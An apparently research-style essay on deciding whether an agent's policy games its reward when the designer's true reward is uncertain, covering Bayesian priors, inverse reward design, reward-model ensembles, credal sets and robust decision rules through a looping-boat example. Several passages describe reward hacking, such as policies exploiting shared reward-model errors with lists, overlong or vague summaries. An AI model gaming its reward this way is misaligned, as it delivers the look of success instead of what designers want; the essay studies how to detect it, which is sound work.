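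How quickly the agreement comes depends on the scale of the rewards. If the judge divides each reward by 1 + L, a designer with a large L becomes almost indifferent between the two runs, as in the calculation of the Jeffreys prior. When the designer chooses the ordinary run once, the share under the uniform prior on L then rises from 24.8 to only 27.8 percent, compared with 48.7 percent in the table.

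Summarizing the posterior by its mean is also risky. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's finding that the best policy under the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstrated behaviour. This happens with the boat after one recorded choice under the uniform prior on L. The posterior mean of L is about 6.2, so looping beats the ordinary run under the mean reward, even though the designer chose the ordinary run.

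Researchers tend to pick priors for convenience. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions that Ramachandran and Amir suggested uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors, among others, and then assumes a uniform one. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a uniform prior, but notes that other priors could include knowledge of the task or the demonstrator. Whether a prior is uniform depends on how the rewards are labelled, so the choice of measure is still a problem when the demonstrations are few or uninformative.

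### Learning from the stated reward

A designer who never demonstrates the task has still written down a reward, and that is evidence too. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, which need not be the one where the agent ends up. The inference has four steps:

1. Choose a prior over true rewards. In their model a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the kinds of terrain a robot crosses.
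2. For each reward the designer could have written, predict how an agent would behave with it in the training environment.
3. Assume that the designer picks a written reward with probability proportional to e^(β × true return of that behaviour). A high β means a careful designer.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the reward the designer did write.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the probabilities must add up to 1 over all the rewards the designer could have written, and each of those rewards requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One is to sum over a random sample of written rewards. The other is to pretend that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

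They then use the posterior to plan cautiously. The agent draws a sample of rewards from it and chooses the trajectory whose lowest return under any reward in the sample is highest. A trajectory's lowest return is meaningful only after the planner fixes a zero point for every reward. They show that if one of two actions has zero value under all the rewards, the agent takes that action unless the other is better under every sampled reward. So when the zero point is the baseline's return, the agent keeps the baseline unless the alternative is better under all the sampled rewards. The posterior weights matter little to this rule, because one pessimistic reward decides the outcome and a larger sample is more likely to contain one.

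In 2017 they tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass, so the designer had never had a reason to penalize lava. The measure of failure was the fraction of runs that touched it. There were four conditions:

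- The robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the weight on lava made no difference in training.
- Two sensors each reported the terrain and always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot saw only 50 numbers per cell, with different distributions for different terrains. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled cells, with values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
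- The robot saw the same numbers, but the designer attached those values to the output of a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains.

"Inverse Reward Design" models reward hacking with a two-sensor condition and compares it to a racing game in which earning points coincides with winning until the agent finds a loophole. An agent that takes the written reward literally heads for the deceptive cells if they are closer. The inverse reward design agent considers a reward that relies on the other sensor equally likely, so it goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

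Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their agent touched lava less often than the literal agent when both had terrain indicators, and results with the 50 raw numbers were similar. Every method did much worse in the classifier condition, partly because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target. The experiments were small simulations, and in the first two conditions the simulated designers wrote their rewards at random. The results support the claim that the context of a written reward carries information, but they don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that cautious planning also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

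### Asking the designer more questions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended the method by having the designer answer a series of questions. In their example, Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-shopping agent until it picks the best flight on her list, a $7 nonstop. She never learns that she forgot to penalize overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picks one. Inverse reward design can't infer the missing penalty either, since her final reward only shows which flight is best.

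Their method instead offers Alice a small set of rewards and asks which she would choose. If one leads the agent to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, her answer shows how she compares two flights that are both worse than the $7 one. Each question is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. In simulations with 100 test environments, it took as few as five of these small questions to produce better choices than repeated use of the original method.

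Their prior illustrates how little these experiments depend on having a well-justified one. They sampled up to a million vectors uniformly, with entries between −9 and 9, and weighted them equally. The true reward in each simulation came from the same collection, and the simulated designer answered with exactly the error rate that the method assumed, so the prior could hardly do harm. One experiment broke this match by drawing true rewards that included interactions between features, which the method assumed were absent. The method then reached high confidence but still produced bad choices in the test environments.

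If we apply this prior to the boat and keep only the positive weights whose ratio lies in the admissible range, we get the earlier uniform measure on a square. If a judge used it, the judge's choice of unit for points would determine the verdict on looping. The prior is fine for Mindermann and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare ways of asking questions.

### Rewards the evidence cannot separate

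Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each reward by the probability of the evidence under that reward. If the evidence is equally probable under two rewards, the ratio of their weights stays what it was in the prior, however much evidence of that kind the judge collects.

The consequence for the poor share is easiest to see if we sort the rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group when they give every possible observation the same probability. Then

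posterior poor share = Σ over groups of (posterior weight of the group) × (prior poor share within the group)

The evidence changes only the first factor. If every group is entirely poor or entirely not poor, enough evidence can settle the verdict. If the evidence identifies a mixed group, the posterior share equals the prior share within that group.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group rewards that predict the same observations. They call this grouping the ambiguity of a model of behaviour, and treat it as a limit on what even infinite data can reveal. Ambiguity between rewards that differ only in ways that STARC removes is harmless to a judge, because these rewards lead to the same verdict on any suspect policy. The ambiguity is harmful when the choice of reward changes how the suspect policy compares with the baseline. Purely optimal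 behaviour leaves a lot of this harmful ambiguity, because it shows which policy is best but not how the designer ranks the others.

The original boat is in this position if finishing and points always rose together in past races. Suppose the designer compared many pairs of runs, each with one boat that finished with 1 unit of points and one that failed to finish and had half a unit. A reliable designer prefers the finisher for every L from 1/20 to 20, so these choices give no evidence about L. A judge who began with a uniform prior on L still has a poor share of 24.8 percent, and one who began with a uniform prior on 1/L still has 99.2 percent.

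Inverse reward design gives the same result. If the designer expected every reward they might have written to produce an ordinary finishing run, then writing "points" was no better or worse than the alternatives under any L. The likelihood is therefore the same for every L, and the stated reward is no evidence about the rate of exchange. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that nobody can infer the weight of a feature that was absent in training.

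A noisy model of choice can hide this by appearing to learn from such comparisons. With a finish worth 1, the finisher's advantage is 1 + L/2, so the model implies that a designer with a large L chooses more consistently. After 100 choices that all favour the finisher, looping has a poor share of 0.2 percent under the uniform prior on L. If each reward is instead divided by L, so that an ordinary run's points are always worth 1, the advantage becomes 1/L + 1/2. The model then implies that a designer with a small L chooses more consistently, and the same 100 choices raise the poor share to almost 100 percent. The designer has never traded a finish against points, so all the apparent information comes from assuming that the designer's noise has a fixed size on one scale or the other. The shortcut in inverse reward design that treats a written reward as β demonstrations has the same weakness.

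Skalse and Abate raise a broader worry about the likelihood. The standard models assume that people choose optimally or with simple random errors, but data show that human behaviour differs from these models. A wrong model can push the posterior towards the wrong reward as evidence accumulates, for example if the designer keeps choosing ordinary runs without knowing about the lagoon.

Where the evidence can't separate the rewards, the judge can keep the prior, keep a set of priors, or look for better evidence. For the boat, the most useful evidence is a direct comparison, in which the judge shows the designer the looping run and the ordinary run, explains the lagoon and the scores, and asks which run they would rather have. If the answer is reliable, the prior no longer matters. If the designer prefers the ordinary run, L is below 5, apart from a possible tie, and the poor share is 1 under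 any measure with a density. If the designer prefers looping, L is above 5 and the share is 0.

Less direct questions help only sometimes. Suppose the judge asks whether the designer would prefer a finish without points or one unit of points without a finish. If they prefer the finish, L is below 1, which also settles the case against looping. If they prefer the points, L lies between 1 and 20, and the poor share is 21.1 percent under the uniform measure on L but 84.2 percent under the one on 1/L. The judge should therefore choose questions whose answers could separate rewards on opposite sides of the boundary, a more specific aim than learning as much as possible about the reward.

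A direct comparison also makes the definition over a set of rewards almost redundant, since the designer has said which run is better. The definition is still useful when a judge must assess many policies, when nobody can ask the designer, or when the runs are too long or complicated for the designer to compare.

### The designer's uncertainty as the prior

If the evidence leaves the prior in place, it matters whose prior it is. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's own uncertainty about how to specify their preferences, and argue against the common alternative of using the beliefs built into the agent. Those beliefs are part of the system under evaluation, so they can't also be the standard for it. Otherwise, a boat with a built-in belief that designers care mostly about points would be judged more favourably because of that belief.

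The measure then represents the designer's uncertainty about their preferences. A judge could in principle ask the designer for the odds that L is below 5, and labels would not affect the answer. But this requires the designer to have preferences, and to be uncertain about them in a way that a single distribution can represent. Marklund and colleagues call parts of the concrete prior in their own example "quite arbitrary".

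Their purpose is to define catastrophic performance, which is worse than merely poor performance. They use two reference values. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a sequence of states that has no connection to the designer's preferences. To make it definite, they take the sequence from the probability distribution with the shortest description in a fixed programming language, such as one that picks every state at random. For a degree η between 0 and 1, an expected return V is η-catastrophic if

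V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

The idea is that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves, and a catastrophe undoes that work. In the gridworld example, one cell is best and another is worst, and the designer is equally uncertain about where each one is. A sequence of states unrelated to those locations is worth 0 on average. Human activity has already brought the state close to the best cell and would keep improving it without the agent. This gives a baseline value of about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. An agent is half-catastrophic if its expected return is 3.9 or less, which is half the baseline.

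That verdict is based on an average over the prior, whereas the poor share is the total weight of the rewards under which the agent does poorly. Suppose the baseline earned 7.8 under every reward. An agent that earned half as much under every reward would average 3.9 and have a poor share of 1. An agent that matched the baseline under half of the rewards by weight and earned nothing under the rest would also average 3.9, but its poor share would be one half, just low enough to avoid being labelled gaming. Averaging also requires the rewards to be on a common scale.

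Their baseline also tests for harm rather than gaming. If nobody deploys a boat, nobody finishes or scores points, so the return is 0 for every L. The looping boat earns 1.2 × L, which is higher under every admissible reward, so it would not be catastrophic, or even harmful, by this standard. That seems right for a boat in a video game, but it means a judge can't use the no-agent baseline to detect gaming when the gamed task still produces something of value.

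### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They train a reward model, a network that scores responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. Many networks fit these choices about equally well, and developers can address this by training several and combining their scores. A judge can treat such an ensemble as a sample from a measure over reward functions. The fraction of members that score a new policy below the baseline then estimates the policy's poor share. The training procedure determines the measure, including through parts of the procedure that nobody thinks of as a prior.

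Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much the members of such ensembles differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which controls the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

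The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. The models disagreed much more about the responses that matter after optimization. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more and overestimated more of the same responses.

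A judge who sampled only fine-tuning seeds would therefore see less disagreement than one who also varied pretraining, even with the same human choices as evidence. The prior persists in practice here because the human data don't distinguish between the models, so the random seed determines which ones the judge consults.

More varied ensembles also worked better. Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to select the best of several Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the original system:

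| Largest reward models, Reddit summaries | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The larger model was trained on the same human choices, so it may share some of the errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the evaluator instead, ensembles still did better than single models, but the evaluator detected more reward hacking in the systems trained by reinforcement learning.

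Their most important result for a judge is that all members of an ensemble can share the same errors. On the assistant task, about half of the answers were lists after training against the ensemble, compared with about 8 percent in the human data, where lists were no more common among preferred responses. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Training against the individual members led to similar changes. In one example, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. The poor share estimated from that ensemble would be 0, and the unanimity would look like strong evidence in the policy's favour.

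Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves responses far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Adding more seeds doesn't help if none of them produces a model that extrapolates differently. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share under the training procedure's measure, but that measure may give almost no weight to the rewards that resemble what people want.

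The poor share has one technical advantage. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt can't show whether a reward model adds a constant to all its scores for that prompt. These constants make the minimum or median score across an ensemble meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training to keep them near zero. A judge who only checks which of two responses each member scores higher doesn't need this correction, because each member adds the same constant to both scores.

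Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including models with one shared body and many output layers, small sets of added parameters for each member, and averages of the parameters of separately trained models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead trains an ensemble of networks to estimate returns, and gives less weight during training to rewards where the networks disagree strongly or the ratings of three simulated annotators vary widely. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents, based mainly on gridworld tests.

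The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement among the ensemble's members, so that low disagreement guarantees a small error. Eisenstein and colleagues found counterexamples for reward models in lists and overlong summaries, where the members agreed and were wrong. Singha's benchmarks may well satisfy the assumption, but a judge would have to check it for each new behaviour, using evidence of the designer's wishes from outside the ensemble.

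## Replacing one measure with a set of measures

When the evidence fits several measures, the judge can keep all of them and look for conclusions that hold under every one. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974), called such a set a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his reason for using one. A person may refuse to give a single probability after concluding from the available evidence that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one of the measures.

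The statistician Peter Walley described such sets in terms of betting. Someone with a single probability has one fair price for a bet. For someone less sure, the lowest price at which they would sell the bet may be higher than the highest price at which they would buy it. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, explains how a list of buying prices determines a set of measures, provided the prices don't commit the buyer to a certain loss. If a bet pays 1 when a policy is poor, its highest buying price is the smallest poor share across the set, called the lower poor share, and its lowest selling price is the largest, called the upper poor share.

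Credal sets are usually closed and convex. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains the limits of sequences of its members. Adding mixtures doesn't change the lower or upper poor share, because the share under a mixture is a weighted average of the shares under its components. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) makes the same point about worst-case expected rewards.

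### The three-way verdict

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the admissible rewards and find those under which the policy is poor.
2. Choose a credal set C of measures on the admissible rewards.
3. Compute the lower share, the minimum of m(poor rewards) over all m in C, and the upper share, the maximum.
4. Return "gaming" if the lower share is above 1/2, "not gaming" if the upper share is at most 1/2, and "undetermined" otherwise.

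If C contains one measure, the two shares are equal and we recover the original definition. If C contains every measure, the lower share is 0 unless the policy is poor under all admissible rewards, and the upper share is 1 unless it is poor under none. The procedure then gives a verdict only when the policy is poor under all admissible rewards or under none of them. Other credal sets lie between these extremes.

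In the boat example, one judge spread weight uniformly over L and another over 1/L, with opposite results. Let C contain both measures and all their mixtures. If c is the weight on the first measure, the looping boat's poor share is

24.8% × c + 99.2% × (1 − c)

The share ranges from 24.8 to 99.2 percent, so the verdict is undetermined. A judge would have to justify a value of c below about 0.66 to return a verdict of "gaming".

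The same set does yield verdicts on other boats. In the table, the looping boat collects different numbers of points, while the baseline still finishes with 1 unit.

| Points from looping | Poor when | Lower share | Upper share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | always | 100% | 100% | gaming |
| 1.06 | L is below 16.7 | 83.3% | over 99.9% | gaming |
| 1.2 | L is below 5 | 24.8% | 99.2% | undetermined |
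| 2 | L is below 1 | 4.8% | 95.2% | undetermined |
| 12 | L is below 0.09 | 0.2% | 45.1% | not gaming |

The procedure can classify some boats that the unanimity test cannot, such as the one with 1.06 units. A designer who valued the points from an ordinary run as much as 18 finishes would prefer this boat to the baseline, so the admissible rewards disagree about it. But its poor share is at least 83.3 percent under every mixture, so the judge can call it gaming without choosing between the two measures. The set is still too wide to decide many cases. It returns "gaming" for boats that collect less than about 1.10 units, "not gaming" for those that collect at least 11.03, and no verdict for those in between.

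The judge should keep the whole set of measures, not just the lowest and highest shares. A looping boat with 1.3 units has a poor share between 16.5 and 98.7 percent, which overlaps heavily with the range for the boat with 1.2 units. Yet the boat with 1.3 units has the smaller poor share under every measure in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that upper and lower values leave out relationships that hold within each measure.

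A judge can also build the set from direct claims about the designer. Suppose the judge claims only that there is at least a 60 percent chance that a finish is worth more than an ordinary run's points. The set contains every measure that gives the rewards with L below 1 a weight of at least 0.6. Looping is poor under all those rewards, so its lower share is 60 percent and the verdict is "gaming". The judge doesn't need a uniform measure or a choice of label to reach this verdict. If the judge could claim only 50 percent, the argument would fail because the lower share would be exactly one half. The family of measures that treat finishes and points symmetrically also has a lower share of exactly one half, so it leaves the verdict undetermined.

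When new evidence arrives, the judge updates each measure by Bayes' rule and recomputes the two shares. Under the noisy model of choice from the previous section, with a finish worth 1 and looping worth 1.2 units of points, the lower share for the mixtures rises from 24.8 to 48.7 percent if the designer picks the ordinary run once. A second such choice raises it to 66.7 percent, which settles the verdict.

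No number of noisy choices would settle it if the judge had started with every measure. One of those measures puts all its weight on L = 20, and Bayes' rule can't move that weight to a reward that started with none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance can't learn, and recommended sets that are nearly as wide but include some minimal assumptions.

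### Two tests around a single measure

A judge often has one measure that seems reasonable and wants to know how wrong it could be before the verdict changes. Robust Bayesian statistics studies such questions by varying the prior over a set and checking whether the conclusion still holds. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, by Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, reviews ways to construct the set. Two standard constructions give simple formulas for the poor share. Let m₀ be the judge's benchmark measure and s the poor share under m₀.

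The contamination test allows a fraction e of the weight to be wrong in any way at all. It uses all measures of the form

(1 − e) m₀ + e q

where q is an arbitrary measure. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, credit this model to the statistician Peter Huber. The poor share is lowest when q puts all its weight on rewards under which the policy isn't poor. The lower share is then (1 − e)s, which is above one half exactly when

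e < 1 − 1/(2s)

The uniform measure on log L gives looping a poor share of 76.9 percent, so the verdict "gaming" holds if e is below about 35 percent. At e = 20 percent, the lower share is 61.5 percent.

The density-ratio test reweights the rewards instead. The judge may multiply the benchmark's density at each reward by a factor between 1 and k, then rescale so that the weights again add up to 1. The relative weight of any two rewards can therefore change by a factor of at most k. After the multiplication and before the rescaling, the poor rewards weigh at least s and the others at most k(1 − s). Both extremes are possible together, so the lower share is

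s / (s + k(1 − s))

This is above one half exactly when

k < s/(1 − s)

For looping, the limit is about 3.3. The verdict still holds if the judge gets the relative weight of any two rewards wrong by a factor of three, but an error of a factor of ten lowers the share to 25 percent.

| Points from looping | Poor share, uniform log L | Gaming while e is below | Gaming while k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
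| 1.06 | 97.0% | 48% | 32 |
| 1.2 | 76.9% | 35% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 61.6% | 19% | 1.6 |

The two tests allow different kinds of error. A contaminating measure can put all its weight on a single value of L, even one to which the benchmark gives no weight, so e can never exceed one half unless every admissible reward makes the policy poor. Reweighting a density can't give weight to a set that had none, so k can grow without limit as the benchmark share approaches 1.

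The judge can also use the test after seeing evidence, by applying it to the benchmark's posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each reward by the same likelihood whether or not the judge has reweighted the prior, so the posteriors also differ by relative factors of at most k. If the designer picks the ordinary run once under the same model of choice, the poor share under the log-uniform prior rises to 89.4 percent and the limit on k rises from 3.3 to 8.4.

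Neither test supports the choice of benchmark. A judge who starts with the uniform measure on L gets a poor share of 24.8 percent and the verdict "not gaming". The same derivations, applied to the upper share, show that this verdict holds under contamination of up to 33.5 percent and reweighting by factors of up to about 3.03. The two judges reach opposite verdicts with almost the same tolerance for error. This is possible because their measures are so far apart that turning one into the other requires relative factors of up to 400.

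### One prior for what the data can settle

A judge who varies the whole prior also varies the part that evidence could correct. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) develops a more selective method for economics. In a set-identified model, even unlimited data can only narrow the quantity of interest to a set of values. Bayesians who use a single prior and statisticians who use none therefore keep disagreeing as data accumulate, which Giacomini and Kitagawa trace to the part of the prior that the data can never revise.

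They split the parameters into a reduced-form parameter, which summarizes what the data can reveal, and a structural parameter, which is what the researcher wants to know. They keep a single prior for the reduced-form parameter but allow many priors for the structural parameter given the reduced-form one.

For the judge, the structural parameter is the reward, and the reduced-form parameter is the group of rewards that predict the same observations. As the previous section showed, evidence changes each group's weight but not the poor share within it. If the judge allows every prior within a group, the poor share of a mixed group can be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

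lower share = posterior weight of the groups that are entirely poor

upper share = posterior weight of the groups that contain any poor reward

Suppose the judge repeatedly asks the designer to choose between a finish without points and one unit of points without a finish. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, independently of the other answers and of L. The answers are then evidence only about whether L is below or above 1. Looping is poor under every reward with L below 1, but under only some of those with L above 1. The uniform measure on log L gives each of these two groups half the weight.

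| Designer's answers | Weight on L below 1 | Lower share | Upper share | Share with log L uniform throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Finish, twice | 94.1% | 94.1% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Points, twice | 5.9% | 5.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

Both methods return "gaming" if the designer chooses the finish twice, but they differ if the designer chooses the points twice. The judge with a single prior still returns "gaming", with a share of 56.4 percent. As the designer repeats that answer, the share approaches 53.7 percent, a limit that comes entirely from the uniform weighting of log L between 1 and 20, which none of the answers tested. The judge who allows every prior within the mixed group returns "undetermined" however often the designer repeats the answer.

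Giacomini and Kitagawa's working-paper version, *Robust Bayesian inference for set identified models*, gives the corresponding result for large samples. The range of posterior means approaches the set of values that unlimited data would leave open if that set is convex, and otherwise the smallest convex set that contains it.

Allowing every prior within a group may discard something the judge knows. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that both a single prior and complete ambiguity can misrepresent what a researcher knows, and propose a framework between the two. The judge could do something similar with the density-ratio test. Suppose that, after two choices of the points, the judge reweights the rewards with L above 1 by relative factors of up to 2 and keeps the groups' weights fixed. The poor share then ranges from 40 to 72 percent, which is much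 narrower than 5.9 to 100 percent but still leaves the verdict undetermined.

### Acting on an undetermined verdict

The judge may have to act even when the verdict is undetermined. Troffaes compares several rules for decisions with a credal set, using a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. There are six options:

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff |
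|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Worst-case expectation, or Γ-maximin, selects the option with the highest minimum expected payoff, which is option 5. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one measure in the set, which leaves options 1, 2 and 3. Maximality discards an option only if a single rival has a higher expected payoff under every measure, which leaves options 1, 2, 3 and 5.

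Option 5 is maximal because no single rival beats it throughout the range. Option 2 beats it when the chance of heads is below about 41 percent, and option 3 beats it when the chance is above 35 percent. At least one of them therefore always beats option 5, so it is never the best and isn't E-admissible. Troffaes adds that someone who picks option 2 with probability 20 percent and option 3 otherwise expects 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than option 5's 2.35. He takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality.

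Including mixtures in the set can change which options are E-admissible, although it doesn't change the lower and upper shares. If the set contained only the two extreme measures, with a 28 and a 70 percent chance of heads, option 3 wouldn't be best under either, so it wouldn't be E-admissible.

With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree, and they also give a reason for the three-way verdict. Suppose the options are the labels "gaming" and "not gaming", and each wrong label incurs a loss of 1. Under a measure with poor share s, the expected loss is 1 − s for "gaming" and s for "not gaming". "Gaming" is better under every measure exactly when the lower share is above one half. "Not gaming" is at least as good under every measure exactly when the upper share is at most one half. Otherwise, each label is better under some measure, so both rules keep both labels.

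A judge can resolve the case if one error is worse than the other. If wrongly clearing a policy is c times as bad as wrongly condemning it, "gaming" is the better label whenever the poor share is above 1/(1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 20 percent. The looping boat's lower share is 24.8 percent, so the judge should act as if the boat were gaming even though the original verdict remains undetermined. The same holds for any c above about 3.03.

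Worst-case expectation would always select a label or declare a tie, but its choice can depend on how the judge scores the actions. If each error has a loss of 1, the label "gaming" has a worst expected loss of 0.75 and "not gaming" has one of 0.99, so the rule selects "gaming". If the judge instead scores each action relative to leaving the boat alone, then leaving it alone scores 0, stopping a poor boat scores +1, and stopping a good one scores −1. The difference between the two actions is the same as before under every reward, but stopping the boat now has a worst expected score of −0.50, so the rule selects leaving it alone. E-admissibility and maximality avoid this problem because they depend only on differences between actions.

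A judge who must choose between policies instead of labels needs expected returns to apply the decision rules, and so must put the rewards on a common scale. If a finish is worth 1, the expected return across the mixtures ranges from 1.30 to 11.03 for the baseline and from 0.36 to 12.03 for looping. Each policy is better under some measure, and worst-case expectation selects the baseline. If an ordinary run's points are instead worth 1 under every reward, looping always returns 1.2 and the baseline's expected return is at least 1.30 under every measure, so the baseline is the only E-admissible option. The poor share, which ignores scale, is undetermined in both cases.

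The choice may also become unnecessary when the judge considers more policies. Before applying any of these rules, Troffaes removes any option if another is never worse and sometimes better. The boat we considered earlier, which circles for a while and then finishes with 1.15 units of points, is never worse than the baseline or the looping boat and almost always better. A designer who can use this policy should therefore use it, whatever the verdict on looping.

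### A series of undetermined cases

Deciding undetermined cases one at a time can mean missing a guaranteed gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adam Elga's example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Some decision rules allow a person to refuse both bets, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga argued that this counts against imprecise probabilities. He later acknowledged that some decision rules forbid refusing both bets, though the encyclopedia notes that one such rule has counterintuitive results in other cases.

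The same can happen to a judge of boats. Suppose a developer proposes looping on one course, which gives up a finish for 0.2 units of points, and a policy on a second course that gains a finish but gives up 0.15 units. Both changes are undetermined under the mixtures, since the second is poor only when L is above 6.67 and has a share between 0.5 and 66.8 percent. A judge who rejects every undetermined change rejects both, even though together they leave the number of finishes unchanged and add 0.05 units of points, an improvement under every admissible reward. The judge should therefore assess related changes together.

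### Lower expectations in a learning agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that extends credal sets with a term recording value from possibilities that observation has ruled out. The agent's sets concern environments, such as how often an arm of a gambling machine pays out, rather than candidate rewards for a designer's intent. The agent therefore implements lower expectations but doesn't test the procedure described here.

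The experiments illustrate how caution can increase regret as well as reduce it. In one experiment, the better of two arms could carry a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds contained this trap, a Bayesian agent whose prior put it in only 1 percent had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1 percent of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

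### Asking the designer

If the designer is available, asking them may take less effort than applying any of these rules. The judge can use the credal set to choose the question, checking in advance whether each possible answer would move the lower share above one half or the upper share down to one half. Asking the designer to compare the looping run with the ordinary run passes this check if the answer is reliable. Under the noisy model above, it was enough for the designer to choose the ordinary run twice.

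Asking for a choice is safer than asking for a value of L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Mark Kaplan's warning that someone forced to name a number may have no reason for that number. It also reports Levi's distinction between a belief that a person has but can't state exactly and a belief that is itself unsettled. Likewise, a designer may have a rate of exchange between finishes and points but be unable to state it exactly, or the rate itself may be unsettled.

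The designer might also say that they prefer neither run. This could mean that they consider the runs equally good, which happens only at L = 5, or that they are undecided. The judge can tell which by improving the looping run slightly, for example from 1.2 to 1.21 units of points. A designer who considered the original runs equally good will now prefer looping, but an undecided one may still prefer neither. If the designer is undecided, there may be no fact about their intent that settles whether looping is gaming, and "undetermined" is the correct verdict.

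## Whether a set of measures avoids the arbitrary choice

The credal set in the boat example contains the uniform measures on L and on 1/L because two judges happened to propose them. A third judge with a different label might have changed the set. In the contamination and density-ratio tests, the judge must choose a benchmark measure and how much contamination or reweighting to allow. Critics can therefore object that a credal set only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection as a regress, because if the evidence can't justify one exact number, it is unclear how it could justify a set of measures with an exact boundary.

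### All measures or a chosen few

Using the set of all measures on the admissible rewards removes the need to justify which measures to include, and relabelling the rewards leaves the set unchanged. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* uses this invariance in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. According to the argument, someone who suspends judgement about a quantity X should treat intervals of X of equal length alike. They should also do the same for 1/X, because it describes the same thing. No single measure meets both demands, but the set of all measures does. The encyclopedia gives an example from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls.

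The price is that "most" stops meaning most, since a judge who keeps every measure is back to looking for unanimity.

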